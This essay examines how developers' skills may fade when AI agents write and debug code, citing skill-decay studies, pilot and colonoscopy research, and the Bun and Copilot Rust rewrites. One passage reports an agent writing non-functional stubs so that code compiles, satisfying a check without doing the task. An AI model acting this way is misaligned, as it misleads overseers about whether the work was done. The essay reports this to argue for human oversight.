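A developer who skims every change to a system for a year becomes less familiar with that system. If agents also do all the debugging that year, the developer may lose more general skills, such as tracing what a program does or working back from a symptom to its cause. Psychologists have studied this kind of skill loss for more than a century, mostly in laboratory tasks and military jobs.

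### How quickly skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. In a typical study, people learned a task, took a test, and took it again after a period without practice. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d for the change in the average score. A d of −1 means that, after the break, the average person scored lower than about 84% of the group had right after training.

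| Time without practice | Effect size | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

Losses tended to be larger after longer gaps in practice, but they didn't grow steadily. Skills don't recover from another month without practice, so the smaller loss at 29–90 days must reflect differences between the studies. Each row comes from different people doing different tasks, and half of all the results come from the first week. The table shows that large losses can happen within weeks, but it doesn't show how any one skill fades over time.

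Later reviews found slower decay over short gaps. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis using only skills that involve movement and found a first-week accuracy loss of 0.13 instead of 1.01. A much larger review of such skills, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who stop practising lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* puts the average loss after workplace training at only 0.38 and finds no clear linear link between the loss and the length of the gap.

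In the 1998 analysis, performance declined more on cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, than on physical tasks, with average effect sizes of −1.15 and −0.75. Accuracy also declined more than speed (−1.00 compared with −0.32). Researchers measured accuracy in 95 of the 109 results for cognitive tasks and 50 of the 69 for physical tasks, so part of the difference between the two types of task may come from how they were measured.

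Arthur and colleagues also left out studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally during the gap. A developer who no longer writes code but reviews it every day is still rehearsing, so she should lose less skill than these figures suggest.

People generally keep a skill longer if they continue practising after they first learn to do it, which psychologists call overlearning. Earlier reviewers thought this mattered more than anything else, but the 1998 analysis could barely test it because only 30 of the 178 results included the information needed. If the earlier reviewers were right, someone who diagnosed hundreds of faults before handing the job to agents should keep the skill longer than someone who had only just learned it.

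### Why relearning is faster

A person who can't recall something may still have part of it in memory. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this by memorising lists of syllables, waiting, and timing how long he took to relearn them. If a skill takes ten hours to learn and four to relearn, the saving in time is 60%.

A developer returning to database work after two years may have forgotten how isolation levels differ. But she remembers that simultaneous transactions can interfere, and she will recognise the explanation when she sees it. She only has to relearn the details, whereas a beginner also has to learn which ones matter.

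People can relearn a skill quickly enough to distort research on retention. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate what people retained from what they relearned. If a test allows several attempts, people improve as they go, so their average score overstates how much they had retained.

This is reassuring for developers who can plan ahead. Someone who will take over a bank's payment system next month can spend a few days refreshing old skills. But a developer who discovers during an outage that their skills have faded has no time to do this, and one who never discovers it won't know to.

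### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how well pilots could still fly without it. Sixteen working pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flight hours, each spent about five hours on the experiment, mostly in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

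To test hand-flying skills, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and then with neither. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with neither in their normal work, but the pilots left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities while approaching the airport area. They did worst when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. The researchers judged these skills rusty but mostly intact.

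The pilots did worse at navigation. A computer normally tracks the plane's position and starts each new leg of the route. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, but seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the flight without any such error. Nearly all of them could still operate the equipment, so Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had trouble keeping track of where the plane was and what had to happen next.

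The researchers then secretly switched off the warning system and made three instruments or instrument systems fail:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

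Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was, and some who did were too late. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they had dealt with the false airspeed reading.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those who thought more often about things unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. But distraction may have made the pilots fly worse during the test without reflecting any lasting loss of skill, and a study of 16 people is too small to show which explanation is right.

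The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred a decline from the pilots' accounts of their training. In a 1971 experiment that the researchers cite, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and compared their skills before and after four months without flying. They retained their control skills well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

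### How far the comparison with programming holds

Some of the pilots' cognitive tasks closely resemble programming tasks. Keeping track of a plane's position is like following two balances through the transfer function, and comparing one altimeter with another is like comparing a stored balance with the ledger.

Flying by hand is harder to match to a programming skill because, apart from typing, writing code is a cognitive task. Remembering whether Python uses `raise` or `throw` is more like remembering the steps of a procedure, which the pilots in the 1971 experiment tended to forget. The pilot studies therefore suggest that memory for syntax and the ability to reason about code can both fade, and they are no evidence that syntax lasts longer.

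A pilot whose instruments fail has to act within seconds, but a developer usually has time to take notes, run the program or ask an agent. Airline pilots also train to a common standard, which developers lack. An agent writes new code each time, while an autopilot does much the same thing on every flight, so a developer who reads the code carefully gets more practice than a pilot gets from watching a screen.

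### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Doctors who use AI to examine images do work closer to code review, since both involve searching for things that are easy to miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. They turned the system on or off depending on the date.

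The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

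But the study was observational, and the centres also became busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that this increase in workload might explain the decline. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. Either the AI didn't make up for the skill they had lost, or something else, such as workload, lowered detection both with and without it.

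van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter with the same title, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. This becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The letter recommends regular work with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

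A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not a significant change after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

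The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians while they were using it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

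### What developers may be losing

None of these studies tested programmers, so applying their findings to developers is an inference. Tracing data through a program and diagnosing faults are cognitive tasks in which accuracy matters more than speed, and skill at such tasks faded most in the 1998 analysis. The skills developers most need for overseeing AI coding tools may therefore be among the first to fade without use.

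Skills may also fade without anyone noticing. A pilot who can't navigate finds out when the computer is off, but a developer whose agent fixes every fault may not face a similar test for years. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with postconditions showed that confidence isn't a reliable guide to skill either.

A developer's skill loss should depend on which work she has stopped doing. Someone who checks invariants in every pull request but lets agents do all the debugging would mainly risk losing her skill at diagnosis. A useful practice routine would start with the work her normal week no longer includes.

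### Ways to stay in practice

Before opening an agent's change, a developer can predict how the code should behave. For the transfer fee, she might predict that the function rejects a transfer of a customer's entire balance. She has to recall the bank's rules to make this prediction, and then she reads the code to find the line that enforces them. If the code does something else, she learns whether the code or her understanding is wrong.

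In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani recommends predicting what might fail, based on his own experience. His *Don't Outsource the Learning* (2026) cites a study in which people made worse decisions if they had access to a language model from the start of a task, because its first answer framed the problem for them. That is a reason to think before using a model, but the finding is about the quality of decisions, not the skills people retain months later.

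Asking the agent to explain its code afterwards is easier. It draws attention to the reasons behind the code, and the two people who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment got the highest quiz scores. But a developer can enjoy reading an explanation without getting better at judging code. The AI-written comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly help programmers spot incorrect postconditions. A developer will probably get more from an explanation if she writes her own first and compares the two.

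She could also write the riskiest part by hand and leave the rest to the agent. In the transfer function, that part would be the transaction. Writing it makes her decide what belongs in the transaction and run into her own mistakes. People find more seeded defects in code they wrote themselves, though their memory of the text could explain that. The danger is that someone out of practice is writing the code where mistakes do the most harm, so the agent should review it.

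When something breaks, a developer can try to diagnose the fault before asking the agent. Osmani suggests writing two or three sentences about the likely cause and using the model's answer to test them. Naming an observation that would disprove the theory also helps. For example, if the theory is that one payment ran twice, a second identifier in `done` would disprove it. Agents now do much of the diagnosis, so it may need deliberate practice more than reviewing does. The best evidence is Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging questions, which is about gaining a skill rather than keeping one. During a live outage, the agent should start at once, and the developer can do the exercise later from the logs.

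Failure drills let developers practice handling events that are too rare to learn from at work. A colleague might stop a test copy of the payment system halfway through a transfer, resend the request, and have the others work out why the balances are wrong. But seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, and they handled the failures no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. A team that rehearses the same crash every quarter may learn to handle only that crash, so whoever runs the drill should change the fault each time and not announce it.

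Teams can also require developers to explain a change before they merge it, which exposes gaps in their understanding while the code is still easy to fix. At the bank, the explanation should cover what happens if the server stops halfway and why each balance has a ledger entry. The practitioners who recommend these comprehension gates offer no controlled tests of them. Developers can also easily get around a gate by having the agent write the explanation, though this is harder if they have to explain the change to a colleague in a two-minute conversation.

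### Agents designed to teach

Some researchers want the agent to prompt learning. In *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a team at Accenture describes SHIELD, a prototype that runs beside Claude Code in the developer's editor. Claude Code records each change it makes, along with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. SHIELD searches these records for concepts the developer may not know and queues a question for her to answer whenever she likes. If her answer reveals a gap, SHIELD writes a short lesson and later checks whether it worked.

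In one example, Claude Code fixes a program that resends failed payment messages at fixed intervals. The program now waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that many programs don't retry at the same moment. SHIELD asks the developer for the key insight behind the change, rates her understanding as partial, and explains the rest.

Mehra et al. report promising feedback from colleagues but have not yet run a user study. SHIELD's design also suits learning new things better than retaining old ones. It can start by scanning code the developer wrote herself and treating every concept in it as known. If she wrote that code three years ago, she may have forgotten those concepts. Asking her about them again every few months would help.

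An optional queue is also easy to ignore when developers are busy. Claude has a Learning Mode, which asks questions and pauses so the user can write code, but according to Osmani almost nobody uses such features for production work.

### What a weekly routine costs

Here is one possible routine for a developer who reviews agents' code most of the day. The times are rough estimates:

| Exercise | Minutes per week |
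|---|---|
| Predict the behaviour of three changes before reading them | 15 |
| Diagnose one fault before asking the agent | 20 |
| Write one risky function by hand | 45 |
| Explain two changes to a colleague before merging | 10 |
| Take part in a one-hour failure drill each month | 15 |
| **Total** | **105** |

The routine takes about 4% of a 40-hour week. In the experiment with small Java tasks, a chatbot saved people about ten minutes of programming per task, so ten or eleven such tasks would save as much time as the routine takes. Writing a function by hand is the longest part, and its value for oversight is uncertain, so a team short of time could drop it and keep the remaining hour. It is not yet known whether an hour a week is enough.

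### A retention test without syntax

A team could find out by testing its developers now and again in six months. If the test used Python, a low score might only mean that someone had forgotten Python. Pseudocode, which describes a program's steps in ordinary language, largely avoids this problem. One question might begin with the bank's rules: no balance may fall below zero, the bank refunds each payment at most once, and every change to a balance needs a ledger entry. Then comes a procedure:

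```
to refund a payment:
    in one serializable transaction:
        stop if the payment has already been refunded
        stop if the shop has less than the payment's amount
        move the amount from the shop to the customer
        add a ledger entry for the refund
        mark the payment as refunded
```

This version is sound. Whoever prepares the test can make defective ones from it:

| Change to the procedure | What goes wrong | What it tests |
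|---|---|---|
| Replace "less" with "more" in the second check | Shops with plenty of money can't give refunds | Tracing the steps |
| Remove the second check | The shop's balance can fall below zero | Invariants |
| Move the last line outside the transaction | A crash and a retry can refund the payment twice | Failure modes |
| Remove the ledger entry | The bank can't explain the new balances | Architectural intent |

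Each developer would see only one version of a procedure, decide whether it is sound, and describe an event that would expose any defect. Some procedures must be sound, or a person could score full marks by rejecting everything. Suppose a test has eight defective procedures and four sound ones. A developer who catches six of the eight and approves three of the four scores 75% on each. If six months later she catches only four defective procedures and still approves three sound ones, the average of her two scores drops from 75% to 62.5%.

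The second test needs new procedures, because people may remember the old answers. Half the team can take version A first and the other half version B, then swap, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in skill. Developers should work without AI and get no feedback until they finish, so that they don't relearn the skill during the test. They should also rate their confidence in each answer, because steady confidence alongside falling scores means they haven't noticed the loss.

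One person's score on twelve questions can easily change by chance, so the team should look at average scores, ideally combined with those of other teams. It could also assign the weekly routine to a random half of its developers. If both halves decline equally, the routine isn't working. If only the half without it declines, the routine is probably worth the hour or two a week it takes.

The test would not measure how well developers read their team's programming language, which overseers still need to do. A developer could answer every question correctly and still approve the Python function that put Ana's rent on Ben's statement. Having developers read a few short programs in that language, and scoring this part separately, would show whether that ability is fading too.

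## Whether people need to keep this knowledge

Testing developers' skills is only worthwhile if they still need those skills. In March 2026, Phoenix rated AI as weak at reasoning about invariants, failure modes and architecture, and reserved that work for people. Agents have since reasoned about all three in very large programs. If agents keep improving, developers may be able to forget this knowledge as well as syntax.

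### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and his team kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects many of the underlying mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes having Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in May. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and he supervised them alone for 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.)

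The agents reasoned about invariants and architecture as well as converting the code from one notation to another. They had to work out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, which involved invariants. The architectural work came when Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts, and the agents worked out where to move code that created circular dependencies between them.

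They also found failure modes. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library finishes closing the pipe a moment later, but by then Rust would already have freed the pipe's memory. The library would have used the freed memory, then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. A second copy of Claude, instructed to assume the code was wrong, spotted the problem even though it saw only the change and none of the first copy's reasoning.

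Two such AI reviewers checked every line. Bun's existing tests also worked on the new version, because the team had written them in a third language. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner read the translation guides, monitored the agents' output, and made sure the AI reviewers were catching real differences. He also read a lot of the new code beside the old, but not all of it. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself.

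The new version of Bun shipped in Claude Code in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found traces of it in his own copy of Claude Code. A stable release of Bun has followed.

Sumner reports 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the rewrite and then broke. All are now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, like the default list in `add_entry`. Here is one of them, simplified:

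```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);   // Rust
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the call inside the brackets, but Rust removes the whole second line from the version users receive. As a result, the file was never added to the list, and some web pages stopped updating properly during development.

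Another regression came from a placeholder value. The agents set a storage block to hold 64 file names instead of 2,048, which lowered the total limit from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and real projects reached the new limit. Anyone who read the comment beside the number, which described it as a placeholder, could have questioned it without knowing Rust.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig, and his relationship with Bun's team had broken down, but the question is fair. One answer is that tests can miss an old bug for years and still detect when new code behaves differently from the code it replaces, though only for behaviour they cover, as the 19 regressions show. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, given the AI reviewers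 and Sumner's own reading. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the rewrite as careful engineering for much the same reason.

The rewrite shows how much one person who knows a program well can supervise, but not whether someone without that knowledge would have succeeded. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, so he probably knew the program as well as anyone. He also kept the translation close to the original so that people who understood the old code would understand the new code too.

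### Rewrites that nobody read in full

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer and involved more people. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines and says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that it took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in AI costs. Stephen Toub drove the work and his teammates reviewed it, but no one read all 800,000 lines.

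That isn't surprising, since one person would have had to read about 11,000 lines every working day. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team split the work into 128 pull requests, used automated tests as well as human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. If those pull requests contained the whole port, they averaged about 6,250 lines. Working in smaller steps at least lets a team notice problems in one step before starting the next.

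Chacon's *Grit* reports that agents have also ported Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, and that the new version passes Git's entire test suite. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. Rewrites used to overrun badly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months could take more than two years, because the old program kept gaining features that the new one then needed.

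*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. Since Bun's migration, speed no longer looks like the main obstacle. But Bun had a thorough test suite and people who knew the code well, and many old systems in banks and governments have neither.

### Finding flaws with AI

Agents also search existing code for mistakes, including security flaws that people have missed. After the merge, Bun's team put the new code through 11 rounds of security review by Claude and dealt with the findings. The team also runs a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. By July, the fuzzer had run the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times. The fuzzer sends each bug to Claude, which opens a pull request that reproduces and fixes it. Claude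 had opened about 15 of these pull requests, which people review.

A person can often confirm that a bug is real without being able to find it themselves. If an input crashes the old version of a program but not the new one, the bug was real and that input no longer triggers it. Deciding whether the fix suits the program's design takes more knowledge.

A search that finds nothing is much harder to judge. Osmani's *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026) includes a notice about Teleport, a software company where 13 engineers spent three months using AI to look for security flaws in its own code. They built a system in which some agents searched, others argued against the findings, and others judged the argument. It did worse than a person who opened one file and typed a plain request. Teleport might have thought its code was safer than it was if it had relied on this system alone.

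### Why developers trust compilers

Developers already rely on compilers to produce processor instructions that few of them read. Perhaps they will soon treat an agent's code the same way.

People have good reasons to trust compilers. A programming language has a definition that determines whether a translation is correct. The same compiler with the same settings normally gives the same result every time. Compilers have also had decades of testing and use, so somebody else has usually run into a bug first. But they still have bugs. Kelley says that Zig's developers stopped turning on one speed improvement by default because of faults in LLVM, compiler software that Rust also uses.

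Instructions in English have no such definition. The instruction "Charge customers 2 cents for each transfer to someone else" doesn't specify what happens to a customer who sends her whole balance. Testing the agent can't reveal the right answer, because the bank hasn't chosen one.

Agents can also behave differently when given nominally identical inputs, as Bhati (2026) notes in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*. This matters less than it would for a compiler, because a team keeps the code an agent writes but regenerates a compiler's output after every change. However, it does make a good result yesterday weaker evidence that the same instruction will work today. Making agents repeatable wouldn't remove the ambiguity in their instructions, since an agent could misread an instruction the same way every time.

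AI models also have a shorter record of testing than compilers, because AI companies replace them every few months and no model gets decades of use. A team can make up for some of this by testing the generated code very thoroughly, as Bun's team did. But a compiler bug affects many users, any of whom may report it, while a mistake in the bank's fee rule exists only at the bank.

Porting a program is the kind of agent work most like compiling, because the old program's output can be used to check the new one. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that does this. After a person approves a plan, Claude rewrites the program and runs both versions on identical inputs. Claude then deliberately adds defects to see whether the tests catch them. The final report labels the new version proven, partly proven or not proven. The add-on can't check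 a new feature this way, since there is no old version to compare it with.

The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks this objection understates what happened with Bun. He says AI can produce and refine highly complex software if people can "build a verification system and give proper direction". That may well be right, but the condition is demanding. For the bank's transfer function, a verification system has to cover crashes and simultaneous payments as well as the three invariants. Proper direction includes explaining the reason for the ledger. An agent can help with both, but somebody has to recognise when either is incomplete.

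### What a calculator leaves to its user

People can trust a calculator for the same reasons they can trust a compiler. It follows exact rules, gives the same answer for the same keys, and has been in use for decades. They can still get a wrong result by typing the wrong number. Suppose the bank charges 3% on a $250 payment, so the fee is 250 × 0.03 = $7.50. An employee who types 0.3 instead gets $75. Someone with a rough sense of percentages will notice the mistake, because even 10% would be only $25.

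The comparison with calculators supports forgetting the steps of long division, which are a bit like recalled syntax, but not forgetting which calculation to do or roughly what answer to expect. Unlike a calculator, an agent can often choose the right calculation and flag an odd result, so its user may need less of this knowledge. But it can also get the calculation wrong, which gives its user more reason to check.

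### Four positions on reading code

Kelley's complaint about unreviewed code is close to the strictest position, that a person should read every change. Doing this well requires all three kinds of knowledge and the ability to read the language. Time is the obvious difficulty. In Bhati's example, an agent produces ten plausible changes an hour, which would leave a reviewer six minutes for each.

Another position is that developers need to read only the risky parts. Osmani doesn't think people must read every line, and Sumner read selectively. This saves a lot of time, but the reader has to know where the risk is. The transfer fee took only three lines, and one of its worst problems was a missing ledger entry.

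A third group would have people read specifications and tests instead of code. Farchi tried this on a simulated bank, and Dix's argument also suggests this approach. Prisma, a company that had memory leaks and lost connections with the old Bun, did something similar. According to Sumner, its engineers tested the new version for those failures, and it passed. They needed to know how their system had failed before, but not to read Bun's Rust code.

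Finally, people can let AI review AI's work. McCreary was largely doing this by October 2026. Many companies still have a person do the final review. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system that has removed a million lines of unused code and more than 16,000 old switches for turning features on and off. Agents prepare the changes, a separate system called CodeCourt validates them, and then the team that owns the code reviews them.

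None of these positions removes the need for all three kinds of knowledge, but people use the knowledge differently:

| Position | Reading the language | Invariants | Failure modes | Architectural intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every change | All of it | Check that the code preserves them | Notice what the code doesn't handle | Notice changes that don't fit |
| Read the risky parts | Those parts | Check them in those parts | Decide which parts are risky | Know which parts the design depends on |
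| Read specifications and tests | Perhaps the tests | State them | Choose which failures to test | Turn the reasons into rules |
| Let AI review AI | None | Confirm that the AI has the right ones | Decide which failures are tolerable | Decide when the design should change |

People need the least knowledge in the last row. If agents learn to propose the invariants and explain the possible failures clearly, a person who knows banking well could make those decisions with only a modest knowledge of software.

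### Reasons to keep people who understand the system

Only people can say what they want, so an agent can't work out by reasoning whether the bank would rather risk a late payment or a double one. A bank manager can answer that question without being able to read code, as long as somebody asks, and a good agent can ask. The agent's need to ask is therefore mainly a reason to keep people who know the bank's business. Technical knowledge matters when the agent doesn't realise there is a question. That seems most likely in old systems, where, as Osmani points out, some of the constraints are outside the code, in people's memories and other teams' expectations.

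Checks can also share the agent's mistake. An agent that assumes all amounts are positive may leave out the check for negative amounts, write tests without any, and then find nothing wrong when it reviews the change. Sumner reduced this risk by hiding the author's reasoning from the AI reviewers, but they still missed the `debug_assert!` error. People also make the same mistakes as one another. A developer could easily read those two lines as equivalent, just as most of Baum and colleagues' reviewers missed a pair of swapped inputs in a large change. A check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading is better protection. Running the old and new programs side by side could have exposed the `debug_assert!` error, but only if someone had thought to test the version that users receive, since the developers' version worked.

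Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began writing stubs, which compile but don't do the work, in place of functions that caused errors. He changed the instructions, and this stopped within a few hours. He didn't need to read every line to discover the problem, and the tests would have exposed many of the stubs later, but he did need to know the failure modes of agents and their tools, such as that a program can compile and do nothing useful. He also knew that a test suite can report success because it has skipped its tests, so he checked for that.

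The remaining reason is that someone has to answer for harm. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes an approach that keeps people "fully accountable for every line that ships". Being accountable for code doesn't necessarily require reading it. The head of an airline can answer for its safety without being able to repair an engine because she employs people who can, asks them for evidence, and can ground the planes. Similarly, a developer who answers for a million lines of code she hasn't read needs evidence she can judge and the power to stop the release, because being able to blame her doesn't make the company's customers safer.

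A weak reviewer may even do harm. If an agent's pull request fixes a bug that pays some customers twice, the double payments continue while the fix waits for approval. Like the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer may also reject correct work and approve mistakes. Catching some mistakes would still be useful, but a reviewer may catch far fewer once agents and tests have removed the easy ones. The bank can measure this by planting defects that pass all its automatic checks and counting how many its reviewers notice. If a reviewer finds none even with plenty of time, the bank should train that reviewer or stop waiting for their approval.

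### From a throwaway script to a drug pump

Suppose an hour of review costs $100 and has a 1% chance of preventing a failure. The review is worth the money only if the failure would cost more than $10,000. But if the reviewer has no chance of noticing the problem, the review prevents nothing, however high the stakes.

Nobody needs to understand the code of a script that renames holiday photos, because the user can copy the photos, run the script and look at the result. But a script that deletes a bank's old customer records can do lasting damage even if the bank runs it only once. Someone should at least check which records it will delete and whether the bank can restore them.

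Bun is somewhere in the middle. Sumner merged the new version before he was confident enough to release it, and early users tried it before the stable release. This approach works when early failures are visible and tolerable. It would work less well for a missing ledger entry, which might go unnoticed until a customer disputed a payment months later.

A payment system therefore needs people with all three kinds of knowledge, but they don't have to use it on every change. They could let agents handle the banking app's colours and menus, and closely read the few functions that move money. This division would be safer if only the ledger code could change balances.

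An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, leaves much less room for error because nobody can take back a dose. Its makers need people who can work out how a dose could go wrong, even if agents write and review all the code. They also need a safeguard, such as a separate device that stops the pump above a maximum rate, in case every reviewer misses the same mistake. Someone has to choose that rate, knowing that a safe limit for an adult could kill a newborn.
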